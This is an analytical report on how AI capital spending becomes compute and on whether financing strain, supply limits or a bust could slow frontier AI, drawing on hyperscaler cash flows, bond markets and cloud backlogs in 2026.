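# Could an AI investment bust or government and military limits on supply slow frontier AI? Evidence from chip, memory and data-centre markets

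## How spending on AI becomes computing power and better models

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The handful of companies that develop them, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have improved their models partly by using more computing power, or compute, every year, and the cost is now large enough to show up in national accounts. American investment in data centres, computer hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to *AI data centers*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI.

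Companies have to raise that money and then find chips, buildings and electricity to spend it on. They could fail at any of these steps, or a government could restrict them. How much this would slow AI progress, if at all, depends on how much compute the money buys and how much that compute improves models, both of which vary.

### Where a dollar goes

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets. In AI, these are mostly data centres, which are groups of buildings full of computers, and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The industry measures the size of data centres by power, so the servers at a one-gigawatt site can draw a billion watts at once.

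Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computer hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, or about 68 cents of each dollar, and land, construction, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion, or about 32 cents. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an account of research by the investment firm Bernstein, gives a similar split and puts generators and turbines at about 6 cents of each dollar and transformers at about 5.

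Most of the 68 cents pays for servers built around accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google (whose chip is the TPU), Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Apart from Huawei, nearly all of these designers have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on the Dutch firm ASML for its most complex machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary working memory (DRAM) mounted beside the chip. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the big American designers' spending on components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

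Chip factories and memory makers, though, each receive only 3 or 4 cents of each dollar spent, according to Bernstein's figures. A shortage of a 4-cent part can therefore delay the rest of the spending.

Electricity is a small share of the cost of an AI data centre, but the chips can't run without a grid connection or a generator. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion. Using that model's inputs for power price, cooling overhead and utilisation, electricity comes to roughly $0.6 billion, about 7% of the total. Nearly everything else is the price of hardware and buildings spread over their working lives, so the total depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. It is $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

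Some capital spending buys no compute in the year the company spends it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of the hyperscalers' budgets goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and part to upkeep. It can take a long time to get from the decision to build to the first useful calculation, although Epoch AI finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

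Because accelerators differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a popular chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

### Who pays whom

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies that own the most data centres. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Meta use part of their compute for their own frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it mostly from hyperscalers and partly from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are younger companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic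 and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

So customers and investors pay the labs, the labs pay the clouds, the clouds pay Nvidia and the other designers, and the designers pay TSMC and the memory makers. Lenders also provide money at several points. For example, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs without buying them. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company set up for the purpose. That company buys the machines in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion in loans has no such promise,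 ranks last for repayment, and pays 8.5%.

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, which the neocloud Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute, since lenders provided these sums for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That is good evidence of what lenders would do in early 2026 but weaker evidence of what they would do in a downturn, because much of the lending relied on the credit of suppliers who profit from the sale, and those suppliers would take losses just as they lost orders. The suppliers' exposure is still growing. Anthropic's plan to go public in November 2026 included a $26 billion private sale of shares to partners such as Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according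 to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The same filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, some of them running to 2045.

### What the labs do with it

A lab uses compute to train the models it will release, to run research experiments, and to serve users (called inference).

The final training run that produces a named model takes up a small share of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final training runs. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese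 developers, final runs took 23% and 12%. These estimates measure spending rather than calculations performed. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Inference competes for compute with both kinds of research use. Compute researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American, for *What is the AI compute crunch*, that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, a company needs close to a hundred times the compute. OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024, then split it about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Press figures collected by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. A lab can shift compute between these uses when it has to, even within a day. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules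 training around its users' peak hours.

### Three slowdowns

A prediction that AI will slow down could mean any of three things. A *spending slowdown* is a fall in the growth rate of AI capex. A *compute slowdown* is a fall in the growth rate of the compute available for AI. A *capability slowdown* is a fall in the rate at which the best models improve. Spending, compute and capability may all still be rising during these slowdowns, only more slowly. A spending slowdown does not guarantee a compute slowdown, which in turn does not guarantee a capability slowdown.

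Compute can grow faster than spending, partly because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that accelerators have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a flat budget buys about 1.3 times as much compute as a year earlier. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has likewise grown about 2.5 times a year, while their hardware cost has grown 1.9 times, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

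The other reason is that compute is a stock and capex pays for a flow. Suppose that companies have added 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, which is close to Epoch AI's measure of growth since 2024, and that the latest year's addition was 6.25 units. The earlier years then brought 2.5 units, 1 unit, 0.4 and so on back, and the whole series sums to 6.25 ÷ (1 − 1/2.5), or about 10.4 units. Ignoring chips that owners retire, the next year could go like this:

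| Additions next year | Units added | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5 times, on trend | 15.6 | 26.0 | 2.5 times |
| Stay flat | 6.25 | 16.7 | 1.6 times |
| Halve | 3.1 | 13.5 | 1.3 times |

If annual additions of compute halved, Nvidia's shareholders would suffer heavy losses, but the world's stock of compute would still grow by 30% that year. That would still be a severe slowdown. With flat additions, the stock would take two and a half years to reach the level the trend reaches in one, and with halved additions it would take five. The shortfall also compounds, so after two years of flat additions the stock would be about a third of what it would have been on trend.

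Assuming flat additions of compute is harsher than assuming flat spending, because the same money buys 30% more compute each year. With that gain, flat spending would add about 8.1 units, and the stock would grow 1.8 times. Spending would have to fall by nearly a quarter to hold additions level. But if compute stopped getting cheaper, for example because memory prices rose, growth in compute could slow even while spending kept growing.

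Retiring old chips has little effect on the stock while growth stays on trend, because 60% of the stock was added in the latest year. Retirements begin to matter once annual additions stop growing. If every chip lasted four years and additions stayed flat, the stock would reach 25 units in three years and then stop growing. Installation also delays the use of new chips. Buyers had received or ordered roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million were running if installation takes two quarters, or 16 million if it takes one.

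The link between compute and capability is even weaker, partly because the five best-equipped labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two labs start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the whole. They double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80% after five. During those years, the labs could maintain their growth even if the world's compute grew more slowly, by outbidding everyone else. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, capex would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has by then started to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Even so, it does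 not expect progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and labs can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

Labs can also get more out of the compute they have. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI considered this a temporary departure and expected training runs to start growing again. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Compute still matters, because having less of it means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, but growth models give different estimates of how much that would slow progress.

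Capabilities could also improve more slowly even while computing power grows quickly. Serving paying customers might take up most of the new chips, leaving few for research. A lab might also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, two months before the filing that showed $900.9 billion of commitments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models.

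### Bubbles, and the routes to a slowdown

A bubble is investment that is not justified by the returns investors could reasonably expect when they paid, so a sound bet that loses money is not a bubble. The definition does not depend on whether the technology works. If the builder of the one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year could reasonably expect only $6 billion a year in rent, the investment was not justified, however good the models that run there. Because the chips might last three years or seven, careful analysts who agree about demand can still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

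An investment bust would slow the addition of new computing power well before it reduced the amount already in use. An owner who has already paid for a data centre will usually keep it running as long as rental income covers electricity, staff and repairs, and if the owner goes bankrupt, a creditor can do the same. The table above gives a rough idea of the result.

*Money* could run short in a bust, or because companies reach the limit of their cash and credit without a crash. Even with enough money, they may not get enough *parts*, because TSMC or the memory makers cannot supply them or charge so much that each dollar buys less. Companies then need *sites and power*, and can own chips but have nowhere to plug them in. *Governments* can intervene at any of these points by restricting exports, claiming chips for their armed forces or refusing permits. A war could also shut down factories that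 no amount of spending would quickly replace.

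## Company spending, cash flow and borrowing

A company can pay for data centres with cash from its existing business or with money from lenders and investors. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, is the usual way to tell which it is doing. A company with positive free cash flow could keep building even if nobody would lend to it, while one with negative free cash flow has to run down savings, borrow or sell shares.

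In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. That is roughly what happened, although the shortfall varied widely between companies.

### The third quarter of 2026

The capex figures and plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally for the four largest spenders. The free cash flow figures come from press reports on the companies' results.

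| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change on a year earlier | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | −$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +30% | +$18.6bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |
| Together | $210.2bn | +84% | −$26.1bn | $720–740bn |

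Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The Financial Times, as reported by the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, uses $75.8 billion for Amazon and gets a total of $207 billion for the four companies, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Oracle, a smaller company whose financial year ends in May, had free cash flow of −$5.4 billion after its capex rose 235%, according to the research firm GlobalData, quoted by IT-Online.

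If the companies keep to their plans for the year, Alphabet has $63–73 billion left to spend in the fourth quarter, Meta $49–59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion. Amazon has only about $44 billion left, if GlobalData is right that the company spent $175.7 billion in the first nine months. That would be a steep drop from the third quarter, so either a lot of equipment arrived early or Amazon will exceed its plan. Together, the four plans imply fourth-quarter spending of $208–228 billion, which ranges from level with the third quarter to about a tenth above it.

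### Why the cash ran short

Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Amazon (2026), but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Free cash flow for the period was −$42.4 billion. The twelve-month figure a quarter earlier was −$7.6 billion, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026), so most of the deterioration came in one quarter. Multiplying that quarter by four would overstate the annual outflow because Amazon takes in a lot of cash over the holidays. GlobalData reports an outflow of $61.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies that the last quarter of 2025 brought in about $19 billion.

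Alphabet's shortfall looks more temporary. Its operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion even though operating income rose 30%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, traces the difference to working capital, the cash tied up in items such as inventory and unpaid bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Part of this went on inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months as Alphabet began selling complete systems built on its TPU chips. Without the working-capital outflow, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. But Alphabet's capex has more than doubled in a year and now takes 40% of revenue, so cash will probably stay tight for the next few quarters. Analysts polled by Fiscal.ai expect negative free cash flow until the quarter ending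 September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in the quarter, about 94% of what it spent, according to figures in TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). It was Meta's first quarter of negative cash flow since it went public in 2012.

Delayed spending added to Microsoft's free cash flow. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that capex fell short of the $50 billion Microsoft had forecast, which its head of investor relations blamed on late deliveries of capacity from third parties. Free cash flow would still have been well above zero with an extra $5 billion of spending. Microsoft expects it to stay positive throughout the financial year to June 2027.

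Profits look stronger than cash flow because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the quarter in which it ran out of free cash. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment that quarter but deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation, so most of the new spending will reduce profit later. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending goes on servers and networking, which it depreciates over six years. Buying that equipment in one such quarter adds roughly $1.4 billion to costs in every quarter for six years.

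### SpaceX's plans

SpaceX may soon be spending as much as the companies in the table. After its listing in June 2026, it planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 amount going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. Both figures come from Finance.ua's account of Financial Times reporting.

The 2026 figure is plausible. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects about $1 trillion of AI capex this year. According to Asianet Newsable, UBS attributes 80% of that, or about $800 billion, to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. Subtracting the $720–740 billion that the first four plan to spend leaves $60–80 billion for SpaceX. This is a rough check, because UBS counts only AI spending, while Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

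The 2027 figure needs more caution because it is larger than any hyperscaler's plan for 2026 and SpaceX would have to raise most of the money. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about six gigawatts in a year. Goldman Sachs and Apollo are preparing to sell parts of a financing package of about $40 billion for SpaceX's chips and computing equipment, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which cites a Bloomberg report. The package is one of the largest of its kind, but it would cover only about a seventh of the 2027 plan.

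### How companies fill the gap

*Bonds* are the largest source of borrowed money. A bond is a loan that the borrower splits into pieces and sells to many investors. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026, according to Reuters. Companies are borrowing much of this money before they need it. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that the company's credit ratings gave it access to debt markets it had not used, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. Within days, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar issue since 2017.

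*Share sales* are newer for these companies, which until recently spent heavily on buying back their own shares. Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, but the sale leaves existing owners with a smaller stake in the company. Meta raised $25 billion from ordinary shares and $12.5 billion from preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary ones for dividends. It intends to sell up to another $60 billion of shares gradually on the open market.

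*Leases and special-purpose vehicles* keep much of the cost out of reported capex. A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists only to own one project. It works roughly like this:

1. A hyperscaler and outside investors set up the vehicle, and the investors put in most of the money.
2. The vehicle borrows more, then buys the land and builds the data centre.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the rent pays the vehicle's interest and gives the investors their return.

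Other investors are funding most of the construction of two projects for Meta, in Louisiana and Texas. The projects should cost $41 billion in total. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has committed to invest 20% of that, or about $8 billion, and will then pay rent from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. The other $33 billion or so won't count as Meta's capex in the years it is spent, but the rent is still a firm obligation. Alphabet has $152 billion of leases that have yet to begin and similar commitments.

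*Private credit* means loans that investment funds make without a bank or a public bond sale. Apollo's financing of TPUs for Anthropic is an example. The terms of these loans are less visible than those of public bonds, so outsiders find it harder to see who would bear a loss.

*Supplier finance* comes from companies that profit from the sale. Broadcom's promise to cover losses on Anthropic's loans is one example. Meta's plan to sell about $95 billion of securities may be another, since Finance.ua says it has the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

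Companies can partly replace one source of funding with another. Maureen O'Connor, who runs high-grade bond sales at Wells Fargo, expects more off-balance-sheet finance for GPUs and TPUs in 2027 because the companies can borrow only a limited amount directly. If she is right, reported capex will increasingly understate the build-out, and a fall in reported capex could partly reflect a change in who owns the buildings.

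### How much they have borrowed

Published totals for 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two:

| Count | Borrowers | Counted until | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG, a data company | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 4 November | $370.7bn |
| Wells Fargo | The same five companies | mid-November | over $200bn |
| Wells Fargo | The five, plus Nvidia, SpaceX and data-centre projects | mid-November | about $400bn |
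| 金融界 | Hyperscalers and data-centre developers worldwide | late October | nearly $368bn |

The LSEG number comes from Reuters, the Wells Fargo numbers from Asianet Newsable, and the last row from *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

The two wide counts agree fairly well, given that several large deals fell between their dates. The figure of $370.7 billion sold by the five companies alone seems too high, because it would leave less than $30 billion of Wells Fargo's wider total for Nvidia, SpaceX and every data-centre project combined.

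Two other estimates sit closer to the low count. Goldman's 35% share, applied to the four largest companies' capex plans, gives about $255 billion for the full year. The British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown (2026) says that hyperscalers account for 8% of dollar bonds issued in 2026 and have sold a further $48 billion in European currencies. Eight per cent of the $1.88 trillion that Reuters gives for American investment-grade issuance is $150 billion, which makes about $200 billion in all. (Hargreaves Lansdown may be using a different total, so this is only a rough check.)

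The five companies have probably sold $200–260 billion of bonds in their own names, and debt for the whole build-out probably totals $370–400 billion. LSEG's figure likely includes debt that the others assign to projects or leave out, but Reuters gives no breakdown to confirm this.

By late October, hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold more than six times as much debt as in the same period of 2025. Amazon had become the fourth-largest bond issuer in the world, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

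### What lenders charge

A credit spread is the extra yield that a borrower pays over government bonds of the same length. If the American government pays 5% and a company pays 6.3%, the spread is 1.3 percentage points, or 130 basis points. It compensates lenders for the risk of default and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. The spread also tends to widen when a company sells more bonds than its usual buyers want, even if investors don't think default has become more likely.

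The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Oracle's five-year swaps reached a record 325.45 basis points in October 2026, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $325,000 a year. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as traders commonly assume, that premium corresponds to a default risk of about 5.4% a year, or nearly one in four over five years. The true risk is probably a good deal lower, because sellers want a profit for bearing it.

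Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta also set records, though far below Oracle's level. Microsoft's remained the cheapest among the largest technology companies.

Borrowing terms have worsened even for Meta, a strong borrower. In early November it sold $15 billion of dollar bonds, and the longest, due in 2056, paid 2.2 percentage points more than Treasury bonds. Similar Meta bonds had paid about 0.9 points less in April. Its bankers spent two days on calls with around 500 investors, and its finance chief joined some of the calls. Meta also told buyers that it would not sell more unsecured bonds before the second quarter of 2027. On 30 October S&P had changed the outlook on Meta's AA− rating from stable to negative, citing uncertainty about its capital spending.

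AA− is still a very high rating. When Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in Europe the next day, investors placed orders for more than €62 billion, a record for a corporate bond sale there.

The higher cost of borrowing hardly matters to Meta's building plans. An extra 0.9 percentage points on the full $15 billion would have cost it $135 million a year, about 0.1% of its planned capex. A limit on how much lenders will provide would matter far more, and Wells Fargo thinks one is near. O'Connor says investors begin to resist at about $25 billion per sale, and bonds from larger sales have been falling in price once trading starts. Bankers now advise each company to sell bonds no more than twice a year.

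Taken literally, O'Connor's limit would let five companies raise $250 billion a year by each selling $25 billion of dollar bonds twice. If capex reaches the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald considers likely in 2027, Goldman's 35% would require $350 billion. The companies would have to raise the other $100 billion in other currencies, through share sales or off their balance sheets. They have already started doing all three, so O'Connor's limit seems more likely to change how they raise money than to limit their spending. It is also a soft limit, since Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in March, although investors were more eager then.

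Index funds also help these companies borrow. They hold bonds in proportion to how much each company has issued, so they have to buy more of Amazon's debt as Amazon borrows more. Hyperscalers made up only about 3% of American investment-grade indices in September, so most bond funds are far from holding too much of their debt.

### Strong and weak borrowers

Neoclouds are much more exposed than hyperscalers. They repay their loans from rents that depend on customers renewing their contracts. If rents fall or a customer leaves, they have no advertising or software business to cover the payments. In early October investors sold off CoreWeave's speculative-grade bonds, which unsettled the wider credit market. Some American data-centre developers have paid as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and 10% on riskier ones.

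At those rates, interest does affect what a company can build. Borrowing the full $44 billion for a one-gigawatt site at 10% instead of 7.2% would add about $1.2 billion to the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. The owner would need to charge about 14% more rent for the same chips or accept a smaller profit.

Neoclouds account for only about 8% of AI capex on UBS's estimate. If they halved their spending and nobody else stepped in, the total would fall by about 4%. UBS therefore expects delayed projects and mergers among neoclouds rather than a broad collapse. That seems right for total spending, but hyperscalers and labs rent from neoclouds and their developers, so trouble at a small builder could leave a much larger customer waiting for capacity. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because third parties delivered late. Those delays may have had nothing to do with finance,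 but a builder running out of money would cause the same problem.

Oracle falls between the two groups. It has a large software business and access to the investment-grade market, and it raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the financial year to May 2026. But it has much less cash coming in than its bigger rivals, so investors price its debt as riskier.

### The share-price falls of October 2026

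Share prices fell in several steps. On 15 October South Korea's main index dropped 7.57%, led by the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, as investors worried about inflation and whether AI investment could last. Meta fell more than 7% on 22 October, the day after its results. Alphabet lost 13%, or about half a trillion dollars of market value, after reporting on 28 October, and Amazon lost 7% the next day. Finance.ua reported that the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their quarterly reports.

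AI spending was a common factor, but each company had other bad news. Meta had booked a $9.9 billion legal charge and planned a new class of non-voting shares, which would dilute existing shareholders. Alphabet's Search business had slowed, and its managers admitted that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary links. Amazon gave a weak forecast for holiday sales. Microsoft also spent more than $45 billion in the quarter, but it had positive free cash flow and faster cloud growth, and its shares rose by almost 3% in late trading. Investors seem to have objected more to spending without cash to cover it than to spending itself.

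Shares fell again on 5 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress and investors began to expect tighter rules for data centres. By mid-November, Amazon was up 15% for the year, Microsoft was up 8% and Alphabet was down 4%. Microsoft was close to its level before its results, when it had been up about 9%, but Alphabet had not recovered its losses.

Lower share prices have little direct effect on a company that builds with its own cash. They matter more now that Meta, Alphabet and Oracle are selling shares to pay for construction. If Meta's share price fell 10%, it would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same $60 billion.

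### What markets can tell us about future spending

Wider spreads have not predicted lower spending so far. In January 2026 the four largest companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion during the year. By October the total had risen to $720–740 billion, even though their borrowing costs had also risen. Some of the rise in spreads came from the extra spending, since the companies had to sell more bonds to pay for it. Spreads can also widen on news about elections or interest rates.

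The accounts are more useful for working out how far spending could fall. If lenders and shareholders had provided nothing in the third quarter, and the companies had no savings to draw on, Amazon would have had to cut capex by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion. Microsoft would not have needed to cut. Their combined capex would have dropped by about 22%, to roughly $163 billion, still 44% more than the four spent a year earlier.

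So a complete loss of outside finance would have caused a severe spending slowdown, but the industry would still have been building faster than in 2025. If spending then stayed flat, the world's stock of compute could still grow about 1.8 times in a year, on the assumptions used earlier for flat spending. This estimate is too pessimistic because the companies also have cash reserves, and some of them could borrow at almost any time. But it also assumes that operating cash flow holds up, which is too optimistic because part of that cash comes from AI labs that pay their cloud bills with investors' money. If the same panic hit the labs, the hyperscalers would lose revenue at the same time as they lost access to credit.

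Company accounts and markets don't show how much compute the spending buys. Microsoft put about three quarters of its third-quarter capex into short-lived assets, mostly processors, and part of that went on higher memory prices. Higher prices alone can raise capex, and it can fall because a delivery is late or because a special-purpose vehicle has taken over a data centre.

Oracle is the clearest case of a company limiting its plans while its credit was under strain. On 28 October, the same month its credit-default swaps hit a record, it said that capex would peak in this financial year and the next. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional finance for AI through its 2030 financial year. Five days later it sold $10 billion of bonds and launched a share sale of about the same size. If both count towards the $20 billion limit, Oracle has already used almost all of it.

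## Demand for computing power and the case for and against a bubble

Borrowing on this scale makes sense only if customers fill the data centres, and so far they have. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, based on the figures for each in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers use the capacity almost as fast as it arrives.

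Some of the growth has little to do with renting out AI chips. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue. Those sales bring in money only once, unlike rent. AI also still makes up a minority of revenue at the two larger clouds, about 15% at AWS and 33% at Azure in the second quarter, according to Business Today's *The AI reality check*, which draws on research by the investment bank Jefferies.

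### Order backlogs

A cloud company's backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil. The four largest backlogs add up to nearly $2.5 trillion. *Oracle Aktie fällt unter 100 Dollar* (2026), a German stock-market article, breaks them down by customer, using a chart that the market commentator Oguz Erkan posted on X.

| Company | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Change on a year earlier | Backlog | Estimated share from OpenAI and Anthropic |
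|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $33.2bn (Azure) | +48% | $677bn | 46% |
| Oracle | – | – | $664bn | 51% (OpenAI only) |
| Amazon | $46.0bn | +39% | $578bn | 46% |
| Google | $30.7bn | +103% | $561bn | 36% (Anthropic only) |

On these estimates, OpenAI accounts for about $785 billion of the total and Anthropic for $330 billion, or 45% together. The split is rough. Microsoft's part has the best support, because Microsoft itself attributed 45% of its $625 billion backlog to OpenAI in January (The Decoder, *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*). Google's part looks too high, because it implies about $200 billion from Anthropic, which lists only $121 billion of commitments to Google in its stock-market filing. In Jefferies' separate estimates for the second quarter, the two labs account for 30–50% of the backlog at each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Business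 Today, *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*).

More than half of the orders therefore come from other customers. Those orders are worth almost $1.4 trillion, well above Jefferies' figure of $816 billion for the hyperscalers' entire backlog in mid-2025, so demand from these customers has grown quickly too. But the hyperscalers will collect the money only if their customers can pay, and the two largest customers need far more revenue than they have now.

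### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. The first version of its filing covered the period to June 2026, and an amendment added the third quarter. The compute costs below are calculated from revenue and from ratios that two press articles took from the filing: Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and *Anthropic shpenzoi 10 miliardë dollarë për fuqi llogaritëse në një tremujor*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

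| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Some press reports put the figure at $17.5 billion, but that is the company's total operating expense. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which add up to $17.5 billion. That total includes salaries, marketing, the cut that cloud resellers take, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Over nine months, compute spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of $18.8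 billion and leaves just under $10 billion for the third quarter.

(The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.29 billion, but most of Anthropic's net loss this year came from changes in the accounting value of notes and derivatives, which have little to do with demand.)

Anthropic spent about $5 billion of its compute bill on short-term contracts. It normally books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it paid well above its long-term prices for extra capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. This is fairly strong evidence of scarcity, since a company with idle chips has no reason to pay a premium for more.

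Anthropic's revenue already more than covers the cost of serving its customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, against $16.3 billion of revenue. At least $5.9 billion of compute went on training, research and internal use. In a downturn Anthropic could save a lot of money by cutting research, but that would slow the improvement of its models.

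Its future bills are much larger. Purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the amended filing, slightly less than the $900.9 billion that Observer reported. The largest are equipment leases linked to Broadcom (about $161 billion) and commitments to Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). The total excludes another $125–150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips because the deal has no fixed dollar amount.

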